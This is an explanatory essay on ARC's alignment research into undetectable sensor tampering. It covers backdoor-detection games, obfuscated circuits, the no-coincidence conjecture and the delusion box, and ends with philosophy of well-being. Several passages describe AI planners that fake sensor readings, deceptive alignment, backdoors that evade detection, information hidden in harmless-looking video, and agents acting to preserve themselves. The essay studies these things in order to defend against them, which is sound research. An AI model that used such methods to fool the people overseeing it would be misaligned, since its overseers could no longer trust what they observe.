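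Christiano replied that nothing would lead a search to select interference the predictor can't forecast. He is worried instead about a predictor that correctly forecasts a good picture from a tampering plan, using the same calculations it uses for honest plans. The search uses only the forecast, just as the search for a prime used only the Fermat test.

The reader accepted that a search could behave like this but doubted that such a predictor could exist. A model that simulates events step by step would have to represent someone reaching for the camera, and good enough tools could find that step. The step would stay hidden only if the model were a disorganized set of shortcuts that process real and tampered scenes the same way. Christiano had in mind something like a scrambled physics simulation. He agreed that this would be a bizarre kind of model, and that it ought to be possible to settle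 whether one can exist.

The example of prime numbers doesn't settle the question, because whether a number is prime may be close to a brute fact with little internal structure. A theft has participants and stages, and a predictor that failed to track them would probably make mistakes on other nights. But the problem can still do harm even if it is classed as a lack of capability. The reader's remedy depends on somebody catching the first case, and nobody catches a fake that is beyond feasible tests. Christiano considers a system that competently disempowers people a failure to be avoided, whether or not it "knows" what it is doing.

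Christiano also considers how to protect the sensors if the predictor can't distinguish tampered outcomes from genuine ones. Random plans would almost never defeat well-built sensors, so another part of the system must be proposing the plans that do. Perhaps that part can only propose tampering by treating it differently from honest work, in which case people could look for the difference there. He thinks this is far from certain, since a proposer might produce successful plans without distinguishing the two either.

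Another approach is to define knowledge precisely enough to check whether an AI system has it. Developers could then monitor how hard it is for the system to answer plain questions about what is happening, and treat growing difficulty as a warning.

### Christiano's 20%

When Christiano wrote the post, ARC's main hope was that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be told apart efficiently. He guessed there was maybe a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

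He had no counterexample. He wanted a function that outputs 1 for either of two clearly different reasons, with no known efficient way to tell which reason applies to a given input. Primality came closest, but good tests for it exist. It also seems odd that a hidden feature could affect a computation's output without being detectable in the computation.

The claim's breadth is a reason to doubt it. It covers every possible computation, so it would have consequences for number theory, physics-like systems and neural networks. Christiano had never seen anything like it and thought such a broad claim was probably false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for the claim, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for other people to search for one.

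Some calculations also show that a structure exists without finding it. For instance, given a list of which workers can do which jobs, a calculation with determinants can show that everyone could have a suitable job, without working out who would do which job.

The estimate doesn't imply an 80% chance that tampering is undetectable, because the general claim could fail for some unusual calculation and still hold for every camera. It could also be true but too weak to help.

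A good test may also exist but be hard to find. People used the Fermat test for a long time before they had a fast way to catch Carmichael numbers. Christiano can easily imagine a training process that learns the Fermat test but not the stronger test, which is more complicated. He would like an automatic procedure that turns the Fermat test into a working test, given a hint shorter than a description of the working test.

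The 2002 test looks like the best candidate for this, because it is the Fermat test with the number a replaced by a + X, where X is a symbol. It compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ. If n is prime, every middle term in the expansion of (a + X)ⁿ has a coefficient that is a multiple of n. When n is 5, those coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5. When n is 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and since 6 is not a multiple of 4, the test shows that 4 is not prime. Christiano said that an automatic way of getting from the Fermat test to a test like this would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the general claim.

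### A game between an attacker and a defender

ARC had proposed detecting hidden behaviour as a test of whether mechanisms can be told apart. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a mathematical game. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. Each model in the game is a function that outputs 0 or 1 for each input, and both players know which class of functions is allowed.

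1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a modified function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the original function with an ordinary random input or the modified function with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and must say which pair it is.

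The defender is like a vault owner who has one plan in front of her and full access to the predictor. The trigger must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, the original and modified functions could be mirror images, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, the functions that output 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four patterns on two points, but they can never produce 1, 0, 1 on three points, because an interval that contains the outer points also contains the middle one.

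Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best success rate falls short of 100% by an amount proportional to dε, until it reaches the 50% that guessing would achieve. The defender's success therefore approaches certainty if and only if ε becomes vanishingly small compared with 1/d. Their proof gives explicit limits. The defender can always achieve at least 1 − 15dε, and the attacker can always hold the defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that neither figure drops below one half. For a class with d = 100:

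| Largest share of inputs the attacker may change | Success the defender can guarantee | Success the attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |

A rarer change is easier to detect here because the defender is given the suspicious input and only has to decide whether the function's answer on it is normal. To win, the defender takes a small random sample of the function's answers and uses it to predict what an ordinary function in the class would answer on that input. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. A rare change seldom appears in the samples, so the vote tends to match the original function. If the function's actual answer differs from the vote, the defender concludes that the function was modified.

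Making these predictions can take exponential time. But if a fast algorithm can learn the functions in a class from random examples, the defender can use it instead and still win, although some classes are easier to defend than to learn.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests on the input, allow an even quicker defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts how many different tests were used to reach the answer and flags the input if the number is unusually high. This takes about as long as running the tree once. It is a small case where examining how an answer was reached provably works, without labelled examples of tampering.

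### When the winning test takes too long

The result for general programs is negative. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates. Circuits have polynomial size if their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Such circuits can carry out practically any computation that people run on real computers, including those of neural networks.

Christiano and colleagues prove that this class is not efficiently defendable if two cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other is that an efficient program can scramble circuits so that no efficient test can distinguish the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even though the original and modified circuits disagree on only one input out of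 2ⁿ.

A defender with unlimited computing would almost always win the same game, because the VC dimension d of these circuits grows no faster than a power of n, while ε is 1/2ⁿ, so dε shrinks towards 0. A defender with limited computing has the same evidence but can't use it. The gap between statistical and computational indistinguishability therefore remains even when the defender can read the whole program.

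It is the best-supported example of a fake that no feasible test would expose, although it depends on unproven assumptions and on an attacker deliberately scrambling the circuit. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are scrambled in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand how they work.

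A defender who knew how the circuit was made could also detect the trigger easily. An owner may therefore have a better chance of detecting a trigger if she has the full record of how developers trained the predictor as well as the predictor itself.

The positive results also need care, because they may not transfer to deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and uncooperatively otherwise. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of this behaviour. The rules of their game force misbehaviour on a randomly chosen input, but nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on one. A defence that relearns the function might also relearn the deception, because a similar learning process produced it. They expect defences like the one for decision trees to transfer better, but they have few examples of them.

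### Must a surprising pattern have an explanation?

Mechanistic anomaly detection requires first finding the usual reason, so it assumes that one exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to discover why.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the principle as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two different inputs the same output. The inputs and outputs are strings of 3n bits. The conjecture concerns circuits with a surprising property, which is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

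When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has none, because it turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast checking procedure that takes a circuit together with some advice, which must be reasonably short, and behaves as follows:

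- If the circuit has the surprising property, some advice makes the checker accept it.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation but doesn't have to be a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random circuits. If it had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Nobody has proved the weaker version, and the Alignment Research Center suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

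If the conjecture is true, an explanation exists and a computer can check it quickly, but the conjecture doesn't limit how much computation the owner would need to find it. The explanation also need not make sense to a person. ARC accepts this because it wants explanations that a computer can use to detect anomalies. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

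Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step toward extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. A pattern in a network's outputs is surprising only if the outputs would otherwise be nearly independent, but in many random networks they aren't. With ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs for different inputs grow more alike with each layer.

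Using an approximation for very wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. ReLU meets this condition once it is shifted down by about 0.4. They propose such networks as a new setting for the conjecture, where the surprising property is instead that no input in a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

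In their view, if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. Both inferences are uncertain because they extrapolate from random networks to a predictor produced by long training.

### ARC's bets in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since mostly put mechanistic anomaly detection on hold, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers. The idea sounds sensible in English, but nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't yet say how it would work.

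ARC instead focuses on estimating a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, such estimates can be at least as accurate as running the network on random inputs, on average over random networks. If a model tampers once in a billion runs, a million test runs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a case, but an estimate from the model's internals might reveal the danger without one. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier ARC experiments, reports that methods of this kind beat naive sampling.

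A finished network could in theory be scrambled to the point of being unreadable, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wants to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. ARC acknowledges that this part of the plan is undeveloped and that researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

Christiano wrote *Returning to ARC* in 2026, when he came back to lead the organization. He describes its programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to produce it, which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

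None of these figures changes his earlier 20% estimate, which was about whether distinct mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently and whether that would suffice to rule out tampering. The bet on how much compute explanations need matters most to the vault's owner. If finding explanations takes much more compute than training, developers could build a predictor that picks excellent-looking plans long before anyone has enough compute to find out why the plans look excellent.

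## Fakes undetectable in principle

A defender with unlimited computing power could almost always recognize the scrambled circuit in the backdoor game. A fake that is undetectable in principle would fool even her, because it passes every physically possible check, now and later. This is easily confused with the much weaker property that the instruments people have can't expose the fake. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, has an exact definition of the weaker property.

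### Two tanks and one gauge

Two tanks hold 4 litres of water between them. Either the first holds 3 litres and the second holds 1, written (3,1), or it is the other way round, (1,3). The only gauge shows the total. Both tanks leak, and the table gives the gauge's first three readings, a minute apart, for two pairs of leak rates.

| Starting state | Each tank keeps 90% a minute | First tank keeps 90%, second keeps 50% |
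|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | 4, 3.6, 3.24 | 4, 3.2, 2.68 |
| (1,3) | 4, 3.6, 3.24 | 4, 2.4, 1.56 |

The readings agree forever if the leaks are equal, so waiting doesn't help. But if the leaks are unequal, the second reading is enough to work out how the water was divided, even though the gauge still shows only the total.

The University of Newcastle's *Lecture 15* calls a system observable if a finite record of its inputs and outputs is enough to work out its starting state, whatever that state is. Only the tanks with unequal leaks are observable.

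Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, gives a test for whether a sensor can distinguish any two states of a system of this kind. The matrix C describes what the sensor reads, and the matrix A describes how the state changes in one step. For a state of n numbers, the test stacks C, CA, CA², up to CAⁿ⁻¹, into one matrix. The sensor can't distinguish two states if multiplying this matrix by their difference gives zero.

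The difference between (3,1) and (1,3) is (2,−2), and C is the row (1, 1) because the gauge adds the two tanks. The first product, C times the difference, is 2 − 2 = 0 because both totals are 4. With equal leaks, CA is (0.9, 0.9), and the second product, CA times the difference, is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. With unequal leaks, CA is (0.9, 0.5), and the second product is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is the gap between the readings 3.2 and 2.4.

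Two rows are enough for two tanks, because every later reading is a fixed combination of the two before it. With unequal leaks, for example, each reading is 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.45 times the one before that. An engineer who knows the leak rates can therefore prove that two particular states will always give the same gauge readings.

A small change would also break the tie between the tanks. If the second tank kept 89% instead of 90%, the second readings would be 3.59 and 3.57, and a precise enough gauge could tell them apart.

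Pouring in more water doesn't help distinguish the two cases as long as the tanks follow these simple rules, because it adds the same amount to the readings in both. But real tanks overflow. If each tank holds at most 5 litres and someone quickly pours 3 litres into the first, a litre spills in the (3,1) case and nothing spills in the (1,3) case. The gauge then shows 6 for (3,1) and 7 for (1,3), so an experiment can reveal a difference that watching alone never would.

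The gauge can't distinguish (3,1) from (1,3), but a dipstick in the first tank could, so the difference is detectable in principle. It could become undetectable if someone emptied both tanks into a bucket. The bucket would hold 4 litres in either case, and if the tanks dried without a mark and nobody kept a record, no instrument could show how the water had been divided.

Calling a fake undetectable may therefore mean that no one could ever have exposed it, that no one can expose it from now on, or only that the victim can't. The divided water is the second kind, because a dipstick would have exposed it before someone emptied the tanks. A fake is undetectable in principle only if nobody can now expose it.

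### Machines that crack an egg

ARC describes a fake that no instrument seems able to detect. An AI secretly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with imitations. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. Sufficiently sophisticated machines could reproduce the results of almost any experiment.

ARC gives this example in reply to the idea of predicting what hypothetical sensors would show. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds. Suppose the owner asks what a camera in the far corner would have shown. If the camera had been there, the AI would have found it and tampered with it, so the correct answer may be the false picture.

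The word "almost" matters because the room physically differs from an ordinary one as long as the machines are at work. They take up space, use energy, and have to respond to each experiment before the experimenter sees the result. A powerful enough microscope would show them unless they also controlled the microscope or what reached the person looking through it. Someone outside their control might find that too much heat leaves the building. The egg is therefore undetectable only to people whose instruments the machines control.

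If the machines controlled every instrument everywhere, the laws of physics would still allow a check that exposed them, but nobody could ever run it. Such a fake would count as undetectable in principle only if "physically possible" excludes checks that nobody could ever run. Even then, it would be undetectable only after the AI built the machines, because the instruments worked properly before that. ARC adds that the example matters only if people can't see anything suspicious in the plan to build the machines.

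An imitation can also pass a test without interfering with the instruments, but then it must have the property the test measures. A false diamond needs more of a diamond's structure as it matches more of a diamond's properties, such as how it conducts heat, bends light and burns. If it passes every test of the stone, it is a diamond with a different history. A perfect fake therefore has to control what people observe, copy everything about the object except its history, or combine the two.

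### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study agents that have complete control over their observations. They divide an agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which stands for the real world, and a delusion box, which every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. The program initially passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that ignores the inner environment and shows whatever the agent has specified.

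Ring and Orseau ask which agents would use the box, and argue that three of the four types they consider would:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes, so it has the box display the maximum reward, 1.
- A goal-seeking agent has the box display the observations that count as reaching its goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent has the box display something easy to predict.
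- A knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently, because the box's output would tell it nothing new about the inner environment.

The reinforcement-learning agent has to be confident enough that the box exists before it will use it. Let p be the probability it assigns to this, and r its average reward without the box. It will start using the box at the latest when p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is 0.5.

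A box that ignores the inner environment is like a gauge stuck at 4 litres, which gives the same reading however the water is divided and whatever the leak rates are. Someone who relies on the gauge can't tell these cases apart, but anyone in the inner environment can see what is happening there.

Events that the box hides from the agent can still affect it. Ring and Orseau consider a second version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent then acts as if its only aim were to survive, because it gets the maximum reward for as long as it stays intact. It can falsify the reward without changing its other observations, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace all their observations, so they can't see a threat coming. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or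 negotiating, before using the box.

Unlike the vault's owner, these agents program the box themselves, reason from a history that includes their own actions, and can restore the true picture at any step. ARC uses the box to describe a more severe case, in which someone else has tampered with the sensors and the victim can neither repair them nor detect the fake, although others can detect it.

ARC argues that an AI could ruin people's sensors without blinding itself. It may no longer rely on those sensors, since it could have built other tools or copies of itself. It could also keep the sensors useful to itself, for instance by hiding real information in a harmless-looking video. Such a video would be detectable in principle, because the AI's own method of extracting the information would expose it, but people might have no feasible way to find that method.

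### The chair at 7:05

A fake that relies on copying has no box or machinery for anyone to discover later. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who was sitting on a chair a minute ago and asks an AI whether this is the same one. The AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and may have no single object that corresponds to the chair. They think it should still say yes, because a person would explain why the chair at 7:06 looks practically identical to the chair at 7:05 by saying that it is the same chair.

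Now suppose that at 7:05 someone secretly replaced the chair with an identical-looking one. The chair looks the same because someone chose a good match, so it would be false to say that it has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

Someone could also replace the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. People might then disagree about whether it is the same chair, as philosophers disagree about the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one by one. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it would still be false to say nothing had happened to the chair.

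The same reasoning helps with the diamond. A quick swap is clearly a robbery and replacing the atoms one by one over many years is a border case, but the usual explanation for why a diamond still looks the same, that its atoms have stayed where they were, is false in both. (A tree also replaces many of its atoms over the years, but that is part of the usual explanation for trees.)

A strawberry made from scratch raises a different doubt. If an AI assembles one on a plate, people may disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why the thing on the plate is the way it is:

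1. An ordinary strawberry is there because someone picked it from a strawberry plant.
2. The plant has its properties because it grew from a seed, which came from another strawberry plant.
3. If we keep going back, we reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant.

The assembled strawberry fails at the first step. If the AI had instead assembled a plant with the right DNA and picked a strawberry from it, that strawberry would fail at the second step.

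A swapped chair would usually leave evidence, such as the old chair in a shed or a receipt for the new one. As with the atom-for-atom copy of a diamond, the swap is undetectable in principle only if no trace of it survives. This is hard to establish because traces scatter rather than vanish. For example, light from the room at 7:05 may have left through a window. Nobody on Earth can catch up with it, but a distant observer with an implausibly good telescope could still see it.

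| Fake | Who could expose it at the time | Who could expose it later |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny machines imitate an egg | Anyone who sees the AI build them | Anyone whose instruments they don't control |
| Delusion box that the victim can't switch off | An onlooker | An onlooker |
| Swapped chair, with traces | Someone in the doorway | Someone who finds the old chair |
| Exact copy of the chair, with no traces | Someone in the doorway | No one |

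All of these fakes were detectable at first. Only the last one becomes undetectable in principle, and only once no trace remains.

### Asking only about the usual story

These examples come from an appendix in which Christiano and colleagues explain what they call narrow elicitation. They want a model to answer only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and only when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what had happened. The model doesn't have to settle borderline cases or teach people new concepts.

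For the chair, the question is whether it looks the same for the usual reason. If it doesn't, the model's answer need not include what happened instead, which might involve technology the person has never heard of. Even "it just happened by chance" would be acceptable, because she would still learn that the usual explanation is false.

People can ask about a usual story even when they partly misunderstand it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows that viruses do. If ten guests fall ill after a party because one of them had flu, the AI should answer that miasma was present, since people use that word for whatever makes illnesses cluster this way. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, it should answer that miasma was not the cause, even though the pattern of illness looks the same. Christiano and colleagues admit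 that the boundaries are fuzzier here than for the chair, and they wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a serious counterexample.

Christiano and colleagues leave out border cases, even though a clever tamperer could aim for exactly those. They argue that when things are going well, people are clearly alive and healthy. If that becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong, and the owner can reject the plan without resolving the ambiguity. They also hope that an AI that keeps people safe will give people time to become wiser and take up the harder questions themselves.

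Narrow questions can distinguish "the people on camera are dead" from "the people are safe for reasons you don't understand", but they can't distinguish ordinary chance from a clever plan that works through something people don't understand and treat as chance, such as tiny machines that influence a person's neurons.

### Must a fake show up in someone's experience?

One participant in the discussion of ARC's report doubted that there is any tampering that no experiment could detect. He had proposed training an AI to suggest experiments that people understand but whose results are very different from what they confidently predict. A plan would fail this test if the AI expected to find such an experiment. When someone objected that there might be no such experiment for some tampering, he replied that he did not yet believe such tampering existed. He argued that beliefs about which world we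 live in must affect the experiences we anticipate.

Part of the disagreement was about which experiments people can use. If they accept only experiments they already understand, they may have to rule out the complicated imaging technique that would expose a convincing fake diamond. If they accept complicated experiments, an AI can also surprise them in a vault that hasn't been tampered with. For example, it might have them combine 1,000 chemicals that they expect to do nothing but that produce self-replicating proteins. This is a serious problem for the proposal, but it leaves open whether a revealing experiment always exists.

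The principle behind the objection resembles verificationism, the logical positivists' view in the 1920s and 1930s that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible experience would count for or against it. On this view, if the diamond's theft could not affect anyone's experience, "the diamond is gone" would not describe a real difference. How plausible this is depends on whose experiences count and at what times.

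*Destroyed traces.* If only future experience counts, facts about the past disappear along with the evidence for them. But a woman who correctly read 3 litres on a dipstick in the first tank is still right about how much water it held after someone empties both tanks into the bucket and burns her notes, and the question she answered still has meaning. A defender of the principle should therefore count experiences that someone had or could have had at the time, such as a glance through the doorway at 7:05. The principle then allows fakes that are undetectable from now on.

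*Disabled checks.* Behind a delusion box, the victim expects the same experiences whether or not the diamond is gone. If only her experience counted, a thief who fooled her well enough would not have stolen the diamond. If other people's experiences count, there is a difference, because the thief expects to find a diamond in his bag, but the victim can't use that difference because she can't look in the bag. One reply in the discussion agreed that beliefs have to show up in anticipated experience, but held that someone could still disconnect a camera from reality completely.

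The predictor forecasts the same picture for a successful swap as for no swap, but it also has to be right about nights when the thief drops his copy. Predicting a swap therefore affects which observations it anticipates, even on a night when the swap succeeds and the camera records nothing unusual.

Hibbard (2012) shows in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent can act on such a difference. In his example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables that follow fixed rules, except that one variable breaks its rule 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and scores a point whenever its choice matches the third. It can work out the third because it always equals the value one of the observed variables had a step earlier.

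This agent can also overwrite both of its observations, as if it had a delusion box. It chooses not to, because its model predicts that it would lose track of the hidden variable and score fewer points. The overwritten observations would not show that anything was wrong, but the agent can predict the loss before it acts. As Hibbard notes, this doesn't contradict Ring and Orseau, whose agents judge success by observations alone.

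Hibbard argues from examples and has no general proof. His approach also requires the designers to describe what they want in terms that match something in the model the agent learns. When they need to describe a diamond and the model is a complicated neural network, finding that match is much of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The objection is partly right, because if the planner's internal state contains the information that an outcome is fake, that state is evidence, and reading it is physically possible. While that evidence exists, the fake can't be undetectable in principle, even if the chair or the diamond is a perfect copy. Reading the state may still be infeasible, as it is for a scrambled circuit. The owner should also read it before the vault carries out the plan, since a later step might erase the predictor's memory.

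### When even the planner can't know

A planner can know that a plan is risky even if no one could determine afterward what happened. Suppose a plan sends the diamond through a sealed machine that returns either the diamond or an exact copy, depending on a random event inside, and then erases every trace of which it returned. No one could tell afterward which stone came out, but a predictor that models the machine accurately would give each possibility a probability of one half beforehand. A truthful reporter would report these odds to the owner, who could refuse the plan and avoid ending up with a stone that no one can identify.

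The problem is worse if the predictor doesn't represent the difference between tampered and genuine outcomes at all. If that difference affects no sensor reading in any situation, training doesn't reward the model for representing it, so the model would have no latent knowledge of it to report.

More observations don't help either, because each is equally likely whether the stone is real or fake. An owner who initially puts the chance of a fake at one in a million has no reason to change that estimate.

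She can still have good reasons to start with a low figure. On a related point, Christiano and colleagues suspect that a dishonest reporter could always find a story that passes every consistency check, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In practice, people also favor simple explanations of the kind that have worked before. The diamond staying on its pedestal is a much simpler explanation than an unplanned swap, in which the diamond disappears, a perfect match takes its place, and every trace of both events vanishes, all by coincidence.

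That argument is weaker when a search selects plans for how good their pictures look, because a fake is then no longer a coincidence. But the search doesn't select for perfect fakes, since a plan that fools the raters scores the same whether or not it leaves evidence they will never see. The search would favour plans that remove such evidence only if later inspections affected the score.

A plan may still destroy evidence as a side effect. If it floods the vault with acid to stop a thief, the acid may also remove the marks that would have shown who took the diamond. The owner can guard against this by having someone watch while the plan runs, or by preferring plans that leave records. No sensor or reporter can protect her against a swap that no planner foresaw, nobody witnessed and nothing recorded. She can only estimate how likely such a swap is, and decide whether a difference no one could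 detect matters to her.

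## Whether a difference no one can detect can matter to a person

Suppose someone replaces a woman's ring, which belonged to her grandmother, with an atom-for-atom copy, and no trace of the swap survives. She wears the copy for the rest of her life and enjoys it exactly as much as she would have enjoyed the original. Philosophers disagree about whether the swap is bad for her.

According to one principle, something affects how well a person's life goes only if it affects that person's experience. This implies that a difference no one can detect cannot matter to a person. The philosopher James Griffin discussed the principle in *Well-Being* (1986) under the name "experience requirement". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* attributes the view to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought that something enhanced a life only if it entered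 consciousness.

Theories that accept the requirement are called mental state theories. The most familiar is hedonism, which in this debate means the view that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. Hedonists accept that outside events can matter through their effects. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a hedonist can agree that winning a Nobel Prize makes someone's life better, but only because of effects such as the pleasure it brings.

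The requirement is about effects on experience, not detection. A counterfeit medicine may pass every check a patient's doctors run and still leave her in pain, so hedonists can agree that it harms her. A fake that is undetectable in principle can't harm her in this way, because any change in how she felt would be evidence of it.

### Three deceptions

The best-known case against the requirement is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. A person floats in a tank while electrodes stimulate her brain to give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. In Nozick's 1989 version, she must choose whether to connect for life. She will not remember choosing, and nobody needs her to stay behind because everyone else has the same option. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that something matters to us besides experience.

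Thomas Nagel concludes that some things can be bad for a person without involving any unpleasant experience. His example is an undiscovered betrayal. In the version Fischer (2009) gives in *Our Stories*, a man's friends and relatives meet regularly to abuse him behind his back, attacking all his work and claiming that he cheats on his wife. He never learns of the meetings, and they never affect anything he experiences. Fischer and his co-author Anthony Brueckner defend Nagel's conclusion.

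Shelly Kagan (1994) compares two lives of a businessman. In one, his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, they only pretend to, for their own gain. He never discovers the pretence, so the two lives feel exactly the same to him.

Kagan's comparison tests the requirement more directly than Nozick's, because the businessman has the same pleasures whether or not he is deceived. Nozick's machine offers a more pleasant life than the real one, so a person who refuses it gives up pleasure for reality, and many other considerations can affect her choice.

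### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from Kagan's case has two premises besides the description of the case:

1. The loved businessman and the deceived businessman have exactly the same experiences.
2. If the experience requirement is true, two lives with the same experiences are equally good for the people who live them.
3. The loved businessman's life is better for him than the deceived businessman's life is for him.
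4. Therefore, the experience requirement is false.

The first step is true by stipulation in the story, and the second makes the requirement explicit, so the dispute is about the third. A hedonist can reject the third step without contradiction, and its main support is that it seems true to most people who consider the case.

Nozick's argument starts from a choice, so it needs more steps. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out a version with the empirical premise that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the experience machine when asked to ignore their responsibilities to others. The next premise is that the best explanation for this preference is that reality matters to these people for its own sake. The argument needs a further step to conclude that reality is good for them.

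The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that last step as another inference to the best explanation, since it would fail as a strict deduction. Most people value wealth, for example, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't value it is making a mistake.

### Caring about something and benefiting from it

A woman may want whales to survive long after her death. If they die out a century later, something she cared about has failed, but it would be odd to say that her own life went worse because of it. To disvalue an outcome is to want it not to happen, and perhaps to be willing to give something up to prevent it. An outcome is worse for her if it makes her life go less well. If everything a person valued were automatically good for her, nobody could knowingly sacrifice her own good for something she valued more.

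Griffin and Nozick reject mental state theories partly because people value many things besides their experiences. Kawall replies that we must also consider how our deep commitments relate to our well-being. A hedonist can accept that almost everyone wants real friends and still deny that having them benefits anyone, apart from the experiences they bring.

Richard Kraut takes a similarly strict position, although he counts the quality of all conscious experience, not only pleasure. As Theunissen explains, Kraut denies that the quality of your life depends on whether your friends actually care for you, or on whether a sunset that moves you is real or simulated. Theunissen calls this proposal striking and radical.

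Two rival families of theories reject the experience requirement. Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she finds out. Few philosophers accept this in its simplest form. In an example from *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, a thirsty person wants to drink what she thinks is lemonade, but drinking it makes her no better off if it is liquid soap. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she knew the relevant facts. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good for a person in themselves. *The Elements of Well-Being* lists pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy.

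The theories can imply different answers about the ring even when they imply the same answer about the friends. The woman's experience is exactly the same in both columns of the table.

| Theory | Is a perfect copy of the ring worse for her? | Are friends who secretly despise her worse for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state theories | No | No |
| Desire theories | Yes, if she wants that particular ring | Yes, if she wants real friends |
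| Objective list theories | Only if owning that ring is on the list, which is unlikely | Yes, if friendship is on the list |

Desire theories have a problem too, because they imply that the experience machine is good for someone who wants only pleasant experiences, although most people think a life inside it would be a poor one.

### Why hedonists distrust the intuition

In real life, people often discover betrayals that were hidden from them. Friends who secretly despise a man are also less likely to help him when he is ill. A hedonist can therefore say that we rightly fear such friends because they usually cause unhappiness, and that the fear persists when a philosopher tells us to assume they will cause none.

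We can change the story to remove the risk. Suppose the friends meet only once, on the night the man dies in his sleep. He can't find out, and they have no time to treat him worse. Anyone who still thinks the meeting was bad for him isn't relying on a real chance of discovery. But fear of discovery could still influence their judgment, because people don't always disregard a worry when asked to.

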